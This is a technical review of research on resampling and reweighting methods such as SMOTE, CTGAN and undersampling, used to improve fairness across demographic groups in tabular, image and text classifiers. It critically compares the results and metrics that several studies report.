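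Suppose the data have lost 60 percent of the 50 sick women among 1,000. That leaves 20 cases among 970 women, or 2.1 percent. Diana and Tolbert assume that the researcher also has a small sample with nobody missing, which gives the true base rate p. If the rate in the depleted data is p_β, the weight for each remaining positive record is

1/β = p(1 − p_β) / (p_β(1 − p))

where β is the share of positives that survived. Here this gives 0.05 × 0.979 / (0.021 × 0.95) ≈ 2.5, so the 20 remaining cases count as 50.

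For people in two groups, such as Black women, the method calculates the survival rate by multiplying the two groups' rates and dividing by the overall rate. If 50 percent of positives survived among Black people, 60 percent among women and 75 percent overall, the rate for Black women is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.4. This requires group memberships to be independent of each other, both in the full data and among the positive cases. The method avoids estimating a separate rate for every combination of groups, some of which may contain very few people.

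The experiments used Adult, COMPAS and a set of 196,104 US census records on employment. In each of 100 runs, the researchers deleted positive cases from the training data at random rates that differed by race and sex. They then trained logistic regressions on the depleted data and on versions of it that had been reweighted, oversampled with SMOTE or undersampled. SMOTE and undersampling rebalanced the race-by-sex groups, not the outcome.

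The article describes SMOTE at this step as equalizing the sizes of the whole groups in one passage, and the number of positive cases in each group in another. Neither would recover the women's original base rate of 5 percent. Equalizing whole groups would at best leave it at 2.1 percent. In the hospital example, with 1,800 sick men, equalizing positive cases would give the women 1,800 sick records and 950 healthy ones, a base rate of 65 percent.

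Diana and Tolbert present the accuracies as box plots and describe them in words, without listing values:

| Data set | Reweighting | SMOTE | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Close to a model trained on complete data | Lower median than reweighting, with many poor runs | Lower median than reweighting |
| COMPAS | Slightly below complete data | Reduced and variable | Widest spread |
| Census employment | About equal to complete data | Better than no treatment, worse than reweighting | Lowest median and widest spread |

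SMOTE clearly beat no treatment on the employment data, and in the Adult data its median accuracy was slightly higher than with no treatment for women and for Pacific Islanders. If SMOTE was adding positive cases, it would have put back some of what the deletion removed, though it would put back the right number only by chance. Undersampling did worst for women in the Adult data.

The researchers call SMOTE and undersampling a "very naive" correction, meant to represent what someone might reasonably try without their method. The comparison favored reweighting in two ways. The researchers deleted records by the same rule that the reweighting formula undoes, so reweighting was unlikely to do badly. Reweighting also had access to a representative fifth of the training data, more than 7,000 records in Adult, which the two baselines did not have. The comparison does not include a model trained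 on those records alone.

An analyst could have used the same sample to estimate each group's true base rate and set the number of positive cases for SMOTE to add. In the hospital example, that would be 30 sick women. SMOTE would then differ from reweighting only in where it put the new cases, so the experiment would have tested the effect of interpolation instead of the value of knowing the base rate.

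## Comparisons on data sets whose groups were unequal to begin with

Most comparisons of resampling methods for demographic groups use data in which the groups were unequal from the start. In Adult, for example, men outnumber women two to one and are about three times as likely to have a high income. Because there is no earlier, balanced version of the data to compare against, researchers score a method by how accurate a classifier is on the test records and how evenly it treats the groups. On these scores, SMOTE does about as well as most neural-network generators, and the balancing target matters at least as much as the choice of generator.

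### Five generators and four targets

Panagiotou and colleagues varied the target and the generator separately. They compared SMOTE-NC with CTGAN, TVAE and two simpler generators, a Gaussian copula and CART (classification and regression trees). The Gaussian copula fits a distribution to each column and estimates the correlations between columns, treating categories as numbers. CART generates a record one column at a time, drawing each value from a cluster of similar real records.

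They paired each generator with four targets on four data sets: Adult, a Dutch census, 30,000 credit card clients and German Credit, which covers 1,000 loan customers. The groups were defined by sex in all four. The classifier, XGBoost, did not use the sex column as an input, and all test records were real. The table gives the results for Adult.

| Target | Reported ROC AUC, SMOTE-NC | Reported ROC AUC, other four generators | Odds gap, SMOTE-NC | Odds gap, other four generators |
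|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 0.798 | | 0.122 | |
| Equal outcomes within each sex | 0.788 | 0.767 to 0.804 | 0.133 | 0.116 to 0.155 |
| Cell balancing | 0.790 | 0.766 to 0.814 | 0.127 | 0.122 to 0.169 |
| Group balancing | 0.758 | 0.754 to 0.768 | 0.160 | 0.116 to 0.140 |
| Ratio matching | 0.768 | 0.766 to 0.780 | 0.095 | 0.079 to 0.137 |

With SMOTE-NC, group balancing gave a lower ROC AUC and a wider odds gap than no rebalancing. It also lowered ROC AUC with every other generator. Ratio matching narrowed the odds gap with every generator except CART.

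The odds gap varied more with the choice of target than with the choice of generator. Averaged over the five generators, it ranged from 0.103 for ratio matching to 0.143 for cell balancing, a spread of 0.040. Averaged over the four targets, it ranged from 0.120 for the Gaussian copula to 0.137 for CART, a spread of 0.017. For the reported ROC AUC, both spreads were about 0.027. A study that paired SMOTE-NC with group balancing and TVAE with ratio matching would report odds gaps of 0.160 and 0.079, and readers would probably attribute the whole difference to the neural network, TVAE. With ratio matching for both, the gaps are 0.095 and 0.079.

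The increase in SMOTE-NC's gap came entirely from true positive rates. The difference between men and women in that rate grew from 0.059 to 0.105, while the difference in false positive rates shrank slightly. This may be because SMOTE-NC fills in categorical columns by vote. If income was one of those columns, most of the artificial women would have been low earners. The article's general scheme would prevent this by applying each generator to one cell at a time, but the article also describes group balancing as adding women without regard to their income.

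Panagiotou and colleagues attribute the success of ratio matching to the small number of artificial records it needs. But ratio matching also triples the share of high earners among the women in the training data, which pushes the model toward predicting high incomes for women. Duplicating or reweighting high-earning women would show how much of the benefit comes from the changed base rate alone, but the experiment included neither method.

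### What the reported ROC AUC probably measures

An ROC AUC of 0.798 is low for XGBoost on Adult, where boosted trees usually score above 0.9. The researchers may have calculated it from yes-or-no predictions instead of predicted probabilities, in which case it would be balanced accuracy at a single threshold.

The article's other numbers fit this explanation. About 25 percent of the people in Adult have a high income, so an accuracy of 0.868 and a balanced accuracy of 0.798 imply a true positive rate of 66 percent and a true negative rate of 94 percent, which are ordinary for this task. In the Dutch census, the two outcomes are almost equally common, so balanced accuracy should nearly equal accuracy, but a real ROC AUC should be higher. The article reports an ROC AUC of 0.817 and an accuracy of 0.819. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with equal variance, 82 percent accuracy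 would correspond to an ROC AUC of about 0.90.

If this is right, the reported ROC AUC depends on the threshold, and a lower value does not show that a model ranks people less well. Adding women until there are as many women as men lowers the share of high earners in the training data from about 25 to 21 percent, so the model flags fewer people as high earners. With SMOTE-NC, the implied true positive rate fell from 66 to 56 percent and the true negative rate rose by nearly two points. Equalizing the numbers of high and low earners makes the model flag more people, which probably helped CART reach its best score, 0.814, under cell balancing. Tuning the threshold might have produced a similar gain without artificial records, but the study did not test this.

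### Other groups and other data sets

The effect of group balancing depended on which groups were balanced. When Panagiotou and colleagues balanced Adult by race instead of sex, the odds gap narrowed with all five generators, from 0.092 to between 0.060 and 0.081. When they balanced the four combinations of sex and race, the gap widened with all five, from 0.205 to between 0.210 and 0.267. Ratio matching narrowed the gap across those four combinations with every generator. CART narrowed it most, to 0.162, while CTGAN reached 0.180 and SMOTE-NC 0.181.

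SMOTE-NC had its best result on German Credit. Equalizing the outcomes within each sex narrowed the odds gap from 0.088 to 0.073 with SMOTE-NC, but widened it with the other four generators. Group balancing made both the gap and the reported ROC AUC worse with all five.

SMOTE-NC could not run on the Dutch census, which has no numerical columns. With CART, the best generator overall, group balancing lowered accuracy there from 0.819 to 0.702. But the odds gap narrowed from 0.092 to 0.081, and the difference between men and women in the rate of positive predictions halved, so a reader who looked only at the fairness scores would have judged the balancing a success.

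The credit card data had an odds gap of only 0.034 before any treatment, so there was little to repair. A second comparison suggests that resampling can do harm in such cases. In *FairUS*, Cohen-Inger, Rozenblatt and colleagues tested Fair-SMOTE, which balances the cells, on nine tasks with a random forest. They define the odds gap as the average, not the sum, of the differences in true and false positive rates.

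| Task and group | Accuracy, no treatment | Accuracy, Fair-SMOTE | Odds gap, no treatment | Odds gap, Fair-SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.682 | 0.674 | 0.278 | 0.154 |
| Bank marketing, age | 0.832 | 0.790 | 0.227 | 0.043 |
| Adult, sex | 0.847 | 0.747 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Adult, race | 0.847 | 0.797 | 0.108 | 0.063 |
| Nursery places, parents' occupation | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.067 | 0.092 |
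| German Credit, sex | 0.727 | 0.747 | 0.065 | 0.071 |
| Recruitment | 0.766 | 0.791 | 0.061 | 0.036 |
| Credit card default, sex | 0.815 | 0.742 | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Diabetes, sex | 0.970 | 0.902 | 0.007 | 0.014 |

Fair-SMOTE narrowed all four gaps above 0.1, with a reduction of more than 80 percent in the bank data. It widened four of the five gaps below 0.07. Cell balancing in effect gives each group its own threshold, so it can create a difference where a model had treated the groups almost alike. Accuracy also fell on seven of the nine tasks, by ten points on the Adult data with sex as the protected attribute.

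Cohen-Inger and colleagues also found that equal group sizes are not always the best target. On COMPAS, the gap narrowed as they added records of the smaller groups, then widened as they added more. Their method, FairUS, uses CTGAN and searches for the best number of records to add. It enlarged the data by about 30 percent on average, compared with about 98 percent for full balancing, and its gap was no larger than Fair-SMOTE's on all nine tasks.

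However, the accuracies in this study look too high. FairUS and another CTGAN-based method reached 0.90 on Adult, while XGBoost reached 0.868 on real test records in the study by Panagiotou and colleagues. The published FairUS algorithm computes its scores on the enlarged data set, so some of the test records may have been artificial.

### Balancing only the number of men and women

Ronval, Nijssen and Bothmann (2024), in *Can Generative AI-based Data Balancing Mitigate Unfairness Issues in Machine Learning?*, balanced only the sizes of the groups. They added synthetic records of women until there were as many women as men, using SMOTE, CTGAN or GReaT, a small language model that writes table rows as text. Their baseline was random undersampling of the men. They used the German Credit data and records of graduate admissions at Berkeley.

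They ran two kinds of test. In the first, they balanced the whole data set and then repeatedly split it into training and test parts, so the test parts contained artificial records. In the second, they set aside a fifth of the real records before generating any artificial ones. The table shows a random forest's results on German Credit. As in the FairUS study, the odds gap is the average of two differences.

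| Method | ROC AUC, test records partly artificial | ROC AUC, real test records | Odds gap, test records partly artificial | Odds gap, real test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling | 0.766 | 0.761 | 0.095 | 0.084 |
| CTGAN | 0.702 | 0.771 | 0.075 | 0.054 |
| GReaT | 0.777 | 0.766 | 0.074 | 0.045 |
| SMOTE | 0.818 | 0.770 | 0.102 | 0.039 |

SMOTE's lead in ROC AUC disappeared on real test records. In the first test, an artificial record of a woman in the test part could lie on a line between the records of two women in the training part, which makes it easy to classify. On real records SMOTE had the highest accuracy, 0.775, and the smallest odds gap, but these advantages depend on very few people. The test part, a fifth of German Credit, has 200 customers, about 60 of them women, of whom perhaps 20 had bad credit. One changed prediction among those 20 moves their rate by five percentage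 points. Across the repeated splits, the odds gaps had standard deviations of around 0.04 to 0.06, larger than any difference between the methods.

On the Berkeley data, SMOTE did much worse than the other methods. Its odds gap was 0.395, compared with 0.179 for undersampling, 0.160 for CTGAN and 0.179 for GReaT. Its difference between men and women in the rate of predicted admissions was 0.398, more than twice that of any other method. Majority votes or rounding in the admissions column may have caused this by turning most of the artificial women into rejected applicants, but the article does not describe how SMOTE handled that column.

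Ronval and colleagues find no clear sign that CTGAN or GReaT outperforms SMOTE. They also say that balancing the sexes tends to improve fairness, but the published tables do not include a model trained on the original data. The tables do support the weaker claim that adding synthetic records of women often gave better scores than deleting records of men.

Groups defined by race can be much smaller than groups defined by sex. In *Affinity Clustering Framework for Data Debiasing Using Pairwise Distribution Discrepancy*, Ghodsi and Ntoutsi (2023) predicted income from census records in five US states, grouping people as white, Black or other. After cleaning, the Montana data had 5,547 people, only about 20 of them Black. Undersampling every category to that size leaves about 60 people, while SMOTE has to turn the 20 into about 5,100.

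Ghodsi and Ntoutsi proposed borrowing records of real people of the same race from states with similar populations. A logistic regression trained on the combined data was more accurate in most of the states than one trained after SMOTE or undersampling, and it usually had a smaller odds gap. But borrowing is also risky, because a category such as "other" probably covers different populations in different states. In Montana, people in that category were originally 37 percent less likely than white people to have a high income, but after borrowing they were 29 percent more likely.

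In Maryland, both baselines also moved the ratio of Black to white base rates from 0.80 to almost exactly 1. Balancing the groups should not do this, because randomly deleting white and Black people should leave their base rates about the same. With more than 4,000 people in each category, chance can't explain the change. Either the researchers also balanced income, or the income values were no longer matched to the right people. A mismatch would by itself make the baselines inaccurate, so the comparison is weak evidence against SMOTE and undersampling.

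### Adding successful applicants or defaulting borrowers

Group balancing, done correctly, does not change base rates. Two other studies, one in hiring and one in lending, deliberately changed them by enlarging particular combinations of group and outcome.

*Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (Hickman, Kuruzovich and colleagues, 2023) used data on 2,501 applicants for service jobs in the United States. The company had passed 60 percent of white applicants to the next stage, 46 percent of Black applicants and 37 percent of Hispanic applicants. The adverse impact ratio, a minority group's pass rate divided by the white pass rate, was therefore 0.77 for Black applicants and 0.62 for Hispanic applicants. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

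Resampling appeals to employers because US law probably forbids models from using race to score applicants, which rules out separate thresholds. Hickman and colleagues expect changes to the training data to be legal. They added or removed Black and Hispanic applicants who had passed to produce training data with ratios from 0.6 to 1.4. They added applicants both by duplication and with SMOTE, which they ran separately within each cell so that every artificial applicant had a known result.

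They then trained 9,702 models on interview transcripts, personality questionnaires or both. In the main test, each model passed its top-scoring 50 percent of applicants. This avoids the usual problem with thresholds, because resampling can change who passes but not how many. The table shows averages over many models, and the ratio compares all non-white applicants with white ones.

| Model inputs | Accuracy: original data | Accuracy: training ratio 1.0 | Accuracy: training ratio 1.4 | Pass ratio: original data | Pass ratio: training ratio 1.0 | Pass ratio: training ratio 1.4 |
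|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.568 | 0.560 | 0.544 | 0.736 | 0.768 | 0.854 |
| Interview transcripts | 0.625 | 0.627 | 0.611 | 0.844 | 0.853 | 0.891 |
| Both | 0.633 | 0.628 | 0.613 | 0.782 | 0.799 | 0.850 |

Removing the racial difference from the training data raised the models' pass ratio by only 0.01 to 0.03. The models worked from applicants' answers, so the added records could affect the ranking only through ways of answering that differ between racial groups. Training data that favoured minority applicants, with a ratio of 1.4, raised the pass ratio more but lowered accuracy by one to two and a half points. Some of that improvement may come from weaker predictions, since a model that chose people at random would have a pass ratio of 1 on average.

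The effect was also modest for the most accurate model, which an employer would probably use. With a training ratio of 1.0, the pass ratio rose from 0.715 to 0.747 for Black applicants and from 0.611 to 0.649 for Hispanic applicants, while accuracy fell from 0.706 to 0.693. Both pass ratios stayed below 0.8. SMOTE did about as well as duplicating real applicants. Also making the groups equal in size tended to add about 0.01 to the pass ratio.

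Accuracy here means agreement with the company's past decisions, and the data did not include job performance. If those decisions were biased, a model that agreed with them less often might have chosen better employees.

The lending study, *Analyzing Data Bias through Data Augmentation* by Porphirio, dos Santos and colleagues, shows what happens when an analyst enlarges a single cell without limit. The researchers chose single women with a high school education who had defaulted on their credit cards, a cell of 154 among 21,000 training records. They enlarged it by duplication and by two versions of SMOTE-NC, one of which brought it to about 5,000. They meant this as a stress test, not as a recommended procedure.

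Linear models learned the false pattern. They flagged more women as likely defaulters, which raised the true positive rate for women but also the false positive rate for both sexes. In a logistic regression, having a high school education rose from the 27th to the 2nd most important input, whether the data were rebalanced by duplication or by either version of SMOTE-NC. In the worst case, a simple neural network trained after SMOTE, the difference between men and women in the rate of predicted default reached 0.24. XGBoost and a nonlinear support vector machine hardly changed.

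Since duplication had the same effect as SMOTE-NC on the linear models, the harm came from the choice of which cell to oversample rather than from interpolation. The meaning of a positive prediction also matters. On Adult, a higher true positive rate for women means the model recognizes more of the high-earning women, but in the credit data a positive prediction could lead to a woman being denied a loan.

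### When the outcome is rare as well

Balancing the groups does not help a classifier that never predicts the outcome. In *Fair for a few*, Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) studied an artificial set of bank account applications modelled on real ones, where 1.1 percent are fraudulent and 4.3 percent come from people aged 50 or over. They undersampled the 900,000 training records to create balanced versions and trained four ordinary classifiers on each. They also tested Learning Fair Representations, a method that transforms the data to hide the group.

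After group balancing, logistic regression, the random forest, the support vector machine and the fairness method predicted no fraud. They were 99 percent accurate, but the ratio of fraud predictions between older and younger applicants was undefined because both rates were zero. The same happened with the original data. Only naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, found any fraud. Group balancing left fraud at 1.1 percent of the records, so the obvious remedy is a lower threshold for predicting fraud.

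Balancing fraud, with or without balancing age, apparently solved the problem, but the reported figures are inconsistent. With all four cells equal, the random forest had a recall of 0.76, a precision of 0.82 and an overall accuracy of 0.79. If 1.1 percent of the test data were fraud, as the article says, that recall and accuracy would give a precision of about 0.04. The ordinary classifiers must therefore have been tested on balanced data. The fairness method, with a precision of 0.02, was evidently tested on the real mix, so the comparison between them is invalid.

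Yalcin and colleagues next searched for the best mix of age groups and outcomes, tuning the threshold at the same time. For logistic regression, the best mix had nearly equal age groups and the original fraud rate, while for the random forest it had equal numbers of each outcome and almost no change in the age groups.

Those optimal mixes were not reliable. The search used a sample of 5,000 applications, and the 1,000 that served as the first test set probably contained about 11 frauds. On that set, logistic regression flagged older and younger applicants at almost the same rate, a ratio of 1.00. On a test set of 100,000, the ratio fell to 0.23, and the random forest's ratio fell from 1.00 to 0.54. The researchers expect some deterioration, but a tuned mix that loses most of its fairness on new data has probably fitted the noise in a few cases.

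### Why the conclusions conflict

The ranking of methods can reverse from one metric to another, even within one experiment. *Evaluating the Impact of Situation Testing on SMOTE-Based Sampling Techniques*, by Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Mc Daid and Loughran, compared six versions of SMOTE on ten data sets with five classifiers, repeating each experiment 50 times. Three versions gave both groups the same base rate while keeping the data set's size, and three made every cell as large as the largest one. Within each set of three, one version chose its seeds at random and two favoured records near the decision boundary.

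All six versions made the groups' rates of positive predictions more alike than no treatment did, which favours SMOTE. Equal base rates did better than equal cells on this measure, and with random seeds they also had the highest accuracy among the resampling methods. But equal cells with random seeds had the highest balanced accuracy of any method, while the versions with equal base rates did worse than no treatment on that measure. Equal cells raise recall in most data sets, and balanced accuracy gives more weight to recall than accuracy does when the outcome is uncommon.

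The choice of seeds had a similarly mixed effect. When base rates were equal, favouring seeds near the boundary over random seeds generally made positive prediction rates more similar across groups but true positive rates less similar.

Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues also tested the second step of Fair-SMOTE, which deletes the records of people whose prediction changes when the analyst switches their sex or race. Used alone on the original data, deletion narrowed the gap in true positive rates in 37 of 75 comparisons and widened it in four, but it lowered balanced accuracy in 35. After cell balancing, deletion generally did not improve fairness further. With seeds near the boundary, it could remove up to half of the COMPAS training records. Some of the benefit attributed to Fair-SMOTE may therefore be available without artificial records.

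Differences in definitions and classifiers explain other disagreements. Panagiotou and colleagues found that cell balancing with SMOTE-NC left the odds gap between men and women in Adult almost unchanged, at 0.127 compared with 0.122. Cohen-Inger and colleagues found that Fair-SMOTE cut it from 0.125 to 0.041. The first study adds two differences and the second averages them, so on the first study's scale the second gap fell from 0.25 to 0.08. The second study used a random forest, whose initial gap was about twice that of XGBoost and left more to correct. Fair-SMOTE also handles categories differently from SMOTE-NC and deletes some records, and it lowered accuracy by ten points, compared with three for SMOTE-NC.

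These comparisons are also not fully independent. German Credit and the credit card data each appear in four of them, so a quirk of either can influence several conclusions. Results for the smallest groups are also noisy. Adult has fewer than 200 high-earning women who are not white. Even if all of them were in the test set, a true positive rate of 0.60 would have a margin of error of about 0.07, which is larger than the 0.024 difference between no treatment and SMOTE-NC with ratio matching when the groups are combinations of sex and race.

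## Undersampling and worst-group accuracy in image and text benchmarks

Random undersampling performs best on image and text benchmarks that score a model by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. On two image benchmarks, networks trained on less than 5 percent of the data did about as well as networks trained on all of it with a specialized method. These benchmarks differ from most comparisons on tabular data, such as patient or customer records, in both what they balance and what they measure.

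### A cue that usually works

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the usual task is to predict whether the person is blond. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, counted the four cells in its training data:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

Only 2 percent of the men are blond. A model that labels every man "not blond" is wrong about every blond man, but its average accuracy barely drops because blond men make up less than 1 percent of the photographs. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which an ordinary network was 95 percent accurate overall and 36 percent accurate on its worst group.

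Three other benchmarks have the same structure. Waterbirds consists of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the kind of bird. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and contradictions are more likely when words such as "never" appear. In CivilComments, the model detects toxic online comments, and comments that mention an identity such as a religion or race are more likely to be labeled toxic.

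In these papers, a "group" is a cell, meaning a combination of label and attribute. Their group undersampling therefore deletes examples until all cells are the same size. On CelebA, this keeps 5,548 of 162,770 photographs, 1,387 from each of the four cells.

### The benchmark results

Idrissi and colleagues compared seven ways of training on the four data sets. For each method and data set, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and chose the one with the highest worst-cell accuracy on separate validation data. The table gives worst-cell accuracy on the test data, in percent, for six of the methods. Reweighting here means drawing rare examples more often during training, much like random oversampling. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) gives the most weight to whichever cell currently has the largest errors.

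| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Outcome undersampling | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Outcome reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Cell undersampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Cell reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

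Cell undersampling matched group DRO within the margin of error on every data set except MultiNLI, and took about 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39. Few MultiNLI sentences contain the misleading words, so removing the cue helps little, but undersampling still discards about 96 percent of the sentences.

Undersampling by outcome alone did worse on average than no balancing. It shrinks the data without weakening the misleading cue, which in Waterbirds is the background. About 95 percent of each kind of bird appears against its usual background, even after undersampling makes the two kinds equally common.

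The untreated model scored 79.7 percent on CelebA here, compared with 36 percent in the experiment by Chaudhuri and colleagues. Idrissi and colleagues tuned it for worst-cell accuracy and chose settings that included a strong penalty on large weights, which discourages overfitting. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-cell accuracy fell by 15.6 points for the untreated model and 10.4 points for cell undersampling, averaged over the four data sets. Undersampling therefore gains about 6 points on CelebA over a carefully tuned model and about 47 over one that was not. Careful tuning requires validation data with the attribute recorded.

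As with Fair-SMOTE, cell balancing affects a flexible model like setting a separate threshold for each sex, here about 2 percent for men and 24 percent for women. None of the seven methods adjusted the threshold directly, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much of the gain that adjustment could achieve.

### Why large networks can do better with less data

Reweighting and undersampling both make the cells count equally, but they can behave differently. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing size on CelebA with reweighted cells. The smallest network misclassified 25.6 percent of the photographs in its worst cell. The largest ones fitted the training data perfectly but misclassified more than 60 percent in the worst cell of the test data. With undersampling, larger networks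 did better. A large network trained on 3.4 percent of the photographs had a worst-cell error of 15.1 percent and an overall error of 11.1 percent, compared with 25.6 and 11.3 percent for the small reweighted network.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorization. A network with enough parameters can use irrelevant details, such as a mark in the background, to memorize each exception. Suppose the cue matches the label in 2,700 photographs and misleads in 300, and the hair is hard to judge in 20 percent of all photographs. A network that relies on the cue has to memorize 300 exceptions, while one that relies on hair has to memorize 600. If training favours solutions with less memorization, the network will use the cue. Undersampling leaves 300 photographs of each kind, so a network that relies on the cue still has to memorize 300 exceptions, but one that relies on hair has to memorize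 only 120.

Reweighting does not change the number of training examples in each group. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, giving extra weight to images of blond men corrects little. In logistic regression with no penalty on large coefficients, if a line can separate the training classes perfectly, the model approaches the same line whatever positive weights the analyst gives the examples.

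Sagawa and colleagues proved their main result only for a linear model and an extreme imbalance, with at most one misleading example in about 2,000. Their simulations showed the same effect when one example in ten was misleading. A strong penalty on large model weights partly restored the benefit of reweighting.

A logistic regression on a table with 14 columns usually can't memorize thousands of patients, so weights still affect the fit and the memorization argument for undersampling doesn't apply.

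Pre-training may matter too. Undersampled Waterbirds has only 224 pictures, but Idrissi and colleagues used a network that had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most models of patient tables are trained from scratch. In the hospital example with 50 sick women among 10,000 patients, cell undersampling would leave 200 records.

### Undersampling as the best worst-case method

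Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, proved that, in some settings, no method can guarantee much better results than undersampling. For a rare outcome, the argument goes as follows:

1. Measure each method by its excess error, which is its error minus the lowest error possible. Half of the test data comes from the small class.
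2. Judge the method by the problem on which it does worst. The best method by this standard is called minimax optimal.
3. With n_min records in the small class, no method can guarantee an excess error below 1/(600 × n_min^(1/3)). The size of the larger class does not appear in this limit.
4. A simple method that uses undersampling comes within a constant factor of the limit. It divides the range of a measurement into about n_min^(1/3) intervals and predicts the more common class in each.

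The size of the larger class drops out because the unknown is how the rare cases are distributed. Suppose a hospital knows exactly how blood pressure varies among healthy patients but has records of only 50 sick ones. Adding records of healthy patients would not help it learn at which blood pressures the sick would outnumber the healthy in a balanced population.

The proof assumes that each record has a single measurement, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that the frequency of values changes gradually along that scale. It shows how quickly the error can shrink, but gives little information about its size. With 50 small-class records, the lower limit on excess error is only 0.05 percentage points. Halving that limit takes eight times as many records.

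A second theorem covers demographic groups, under the assumption that people with the same measurements have the same risk in every group. The limit then depends on the overlap τ between the groups' measurements, which is 0 if they share no values and 1 if their distributions are identical. In place of n_min, the formula has

n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ

where n_maj is the number of records in the larger group. For 1,000 women and 9,000 men, this is 2,000 with no overlap, 6,000 with an overlap of 0.5 and 10,000 with complete overlap. The guarantee for undersampling depends only on the 1,000 women, so it is close to the best possible only when the overlap is far below 1/9. Men's and women's blood pressures overlap much more than that, and the records of men are then useful for predicting risk in women. The theorem also doesn't apply when men and women with the same measurements have different risks,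 which is often the problem that group balancing is supposed to solve.

Chatterji and colleagues list SMOTE among the general-purpose methods that use no knowledge of how the training and test data differ. In the worst case, such methods improve on undersampling by at most a constant factor. In a small experiment with 2,500 cat pictures and 500 dog pictures, adding dogs raised accuracy by about 6 points, while adding cats made little difference and sometimes lowered it.

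### How extra records can move the boundary

Chaudhuri and colleagues explain the benefit of undersampling geometrically. They study two classes that a straight line can separate perfectly, and place the line halfway between the classes' closest points. A larger sample contains more extreme points, so the larger class extends further towards the smaller one and shifts the line in that direction.

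Suppose a test result is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −5 for healthy patients and 5 for sick ones. Among 10,000 healthy patients, the highest result will typically be about −1.1, and among 100 sick patients, the lowest will be about 2.5. A model that puts its cutoff midway between these two results will place it at about 0.7, and will miss more sick patients than it would with a cutoff at 0. If the analyst keeps only 100 healthy patients, their highest result will be about −2.5 and the cutoff will move back to about 0.

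Whether undersampling helps depends on the tails of the distribution. If results are spread evenly up to a fixed limit, the most extreme result is almost the same among 100 patients as among 10,000, and undersampling brings no benefit. When the cells are unequal in size, the extra points tilt the dividing line towards the misleading cue instead of shifting it. The proofs assume that all four cells have the same symmetrical shape and that the classes are perfectly separable, but sick and healthy patients usually overlap.

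To test the idea, Chaudhuri and colleagues trained a network on all the data, then retrained only its final layer on balanced cells. Worst-cell accuracy rose from 36 to 83 percent on CelebA and from 63 to 88 percent on Waterbirds. The pattern was similar when they reduced the network's 2,048 features to four.

Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95 to 91 percent. If the test photographs have about the same mix of groups as the training data, the balanced model correctly classifies about 4 more blond men in every 1,000 photographs but makes about 44 more errors on everyone else. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that relying on a misleading cue can improve predictions on data that resemble the training data. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse an error is for people in the group with the lowest accuracy.

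### Balancing men and women alone

These results support cell undersampling, but many studies of demographic groups undersample by group only. In CelebA, that would mean deleting images of women until there are 68,261 of each sex. The share of each sex that is blond would stay the same, so women's odds of being blond would still be about 15 times men's, and sex would be almost as useful a cue to a model as before.

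A study that cuts the number of men to match the number of women therefore can't cite the benchmarks as evidence that its baseline is strong. A generative model that beats that baseline hasn't beaten the method that did well on CelebA. To make that comparison, researchers have to undersample by cell, which can leave very few positive cases, and report worst-cell accuracy alongside calibration.

Balancing by group can also miss the feature that causes a performance gap. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex than the other, and resampling by sex did not help. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and electrocardiogram wires to predict disease, and that these appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays. When researchers balanced the test images by these objects,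 performance was equal for both sexes.

Alloula and colleagues built a similar problem from X-rays, using a pacemaker as the cue. Its presence or absence matched the diagnosis in 95 percent of images for one sex and 80 percent for the other. Both sexes were equally numerous and equally often sick, so balancing by sex, or by sex and diagnosis, does not change the data. Across four such data sets and 306 trained models, some groupings improved performance greatly and others made it worse than no rebalancing. The groupings that helped were those that could bring the training data close to a population without the misleading link. Balancing something other than sex may therefore be the easiest way to close a performance gap between men and women.

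### Levelling down

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) argue in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that fairness methods for image models often narrow gaps by making predictions worse for everyone. A large network makes almost no errors on its training images, so a rule that equalizes training errors between men and women has almost nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images. A method can still narrow it by making the network less accurate, since random guessing would produce no gap.

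In one study, researchers trained networks to recognize attributes such as eyeglasses in CelebA and compared existing fairness methods with untreated networks. All the existing methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served sex. Reweighting cut the gap in true positive rates from 15.2 to 7.7 points, but about two-thirds of that came from a fall in the higher rate, from 72.3 to 67.4 percent. The rest was a real improvement in the lower rate, from 57.1 to 59.7 percent, though accuracy fell slightly for both sexes.

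*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down is often the best solution to the problem developers set. If they require equal rates and otherwise maximize accuracy, lowering the higher rate can sacrifice the least accuracy.

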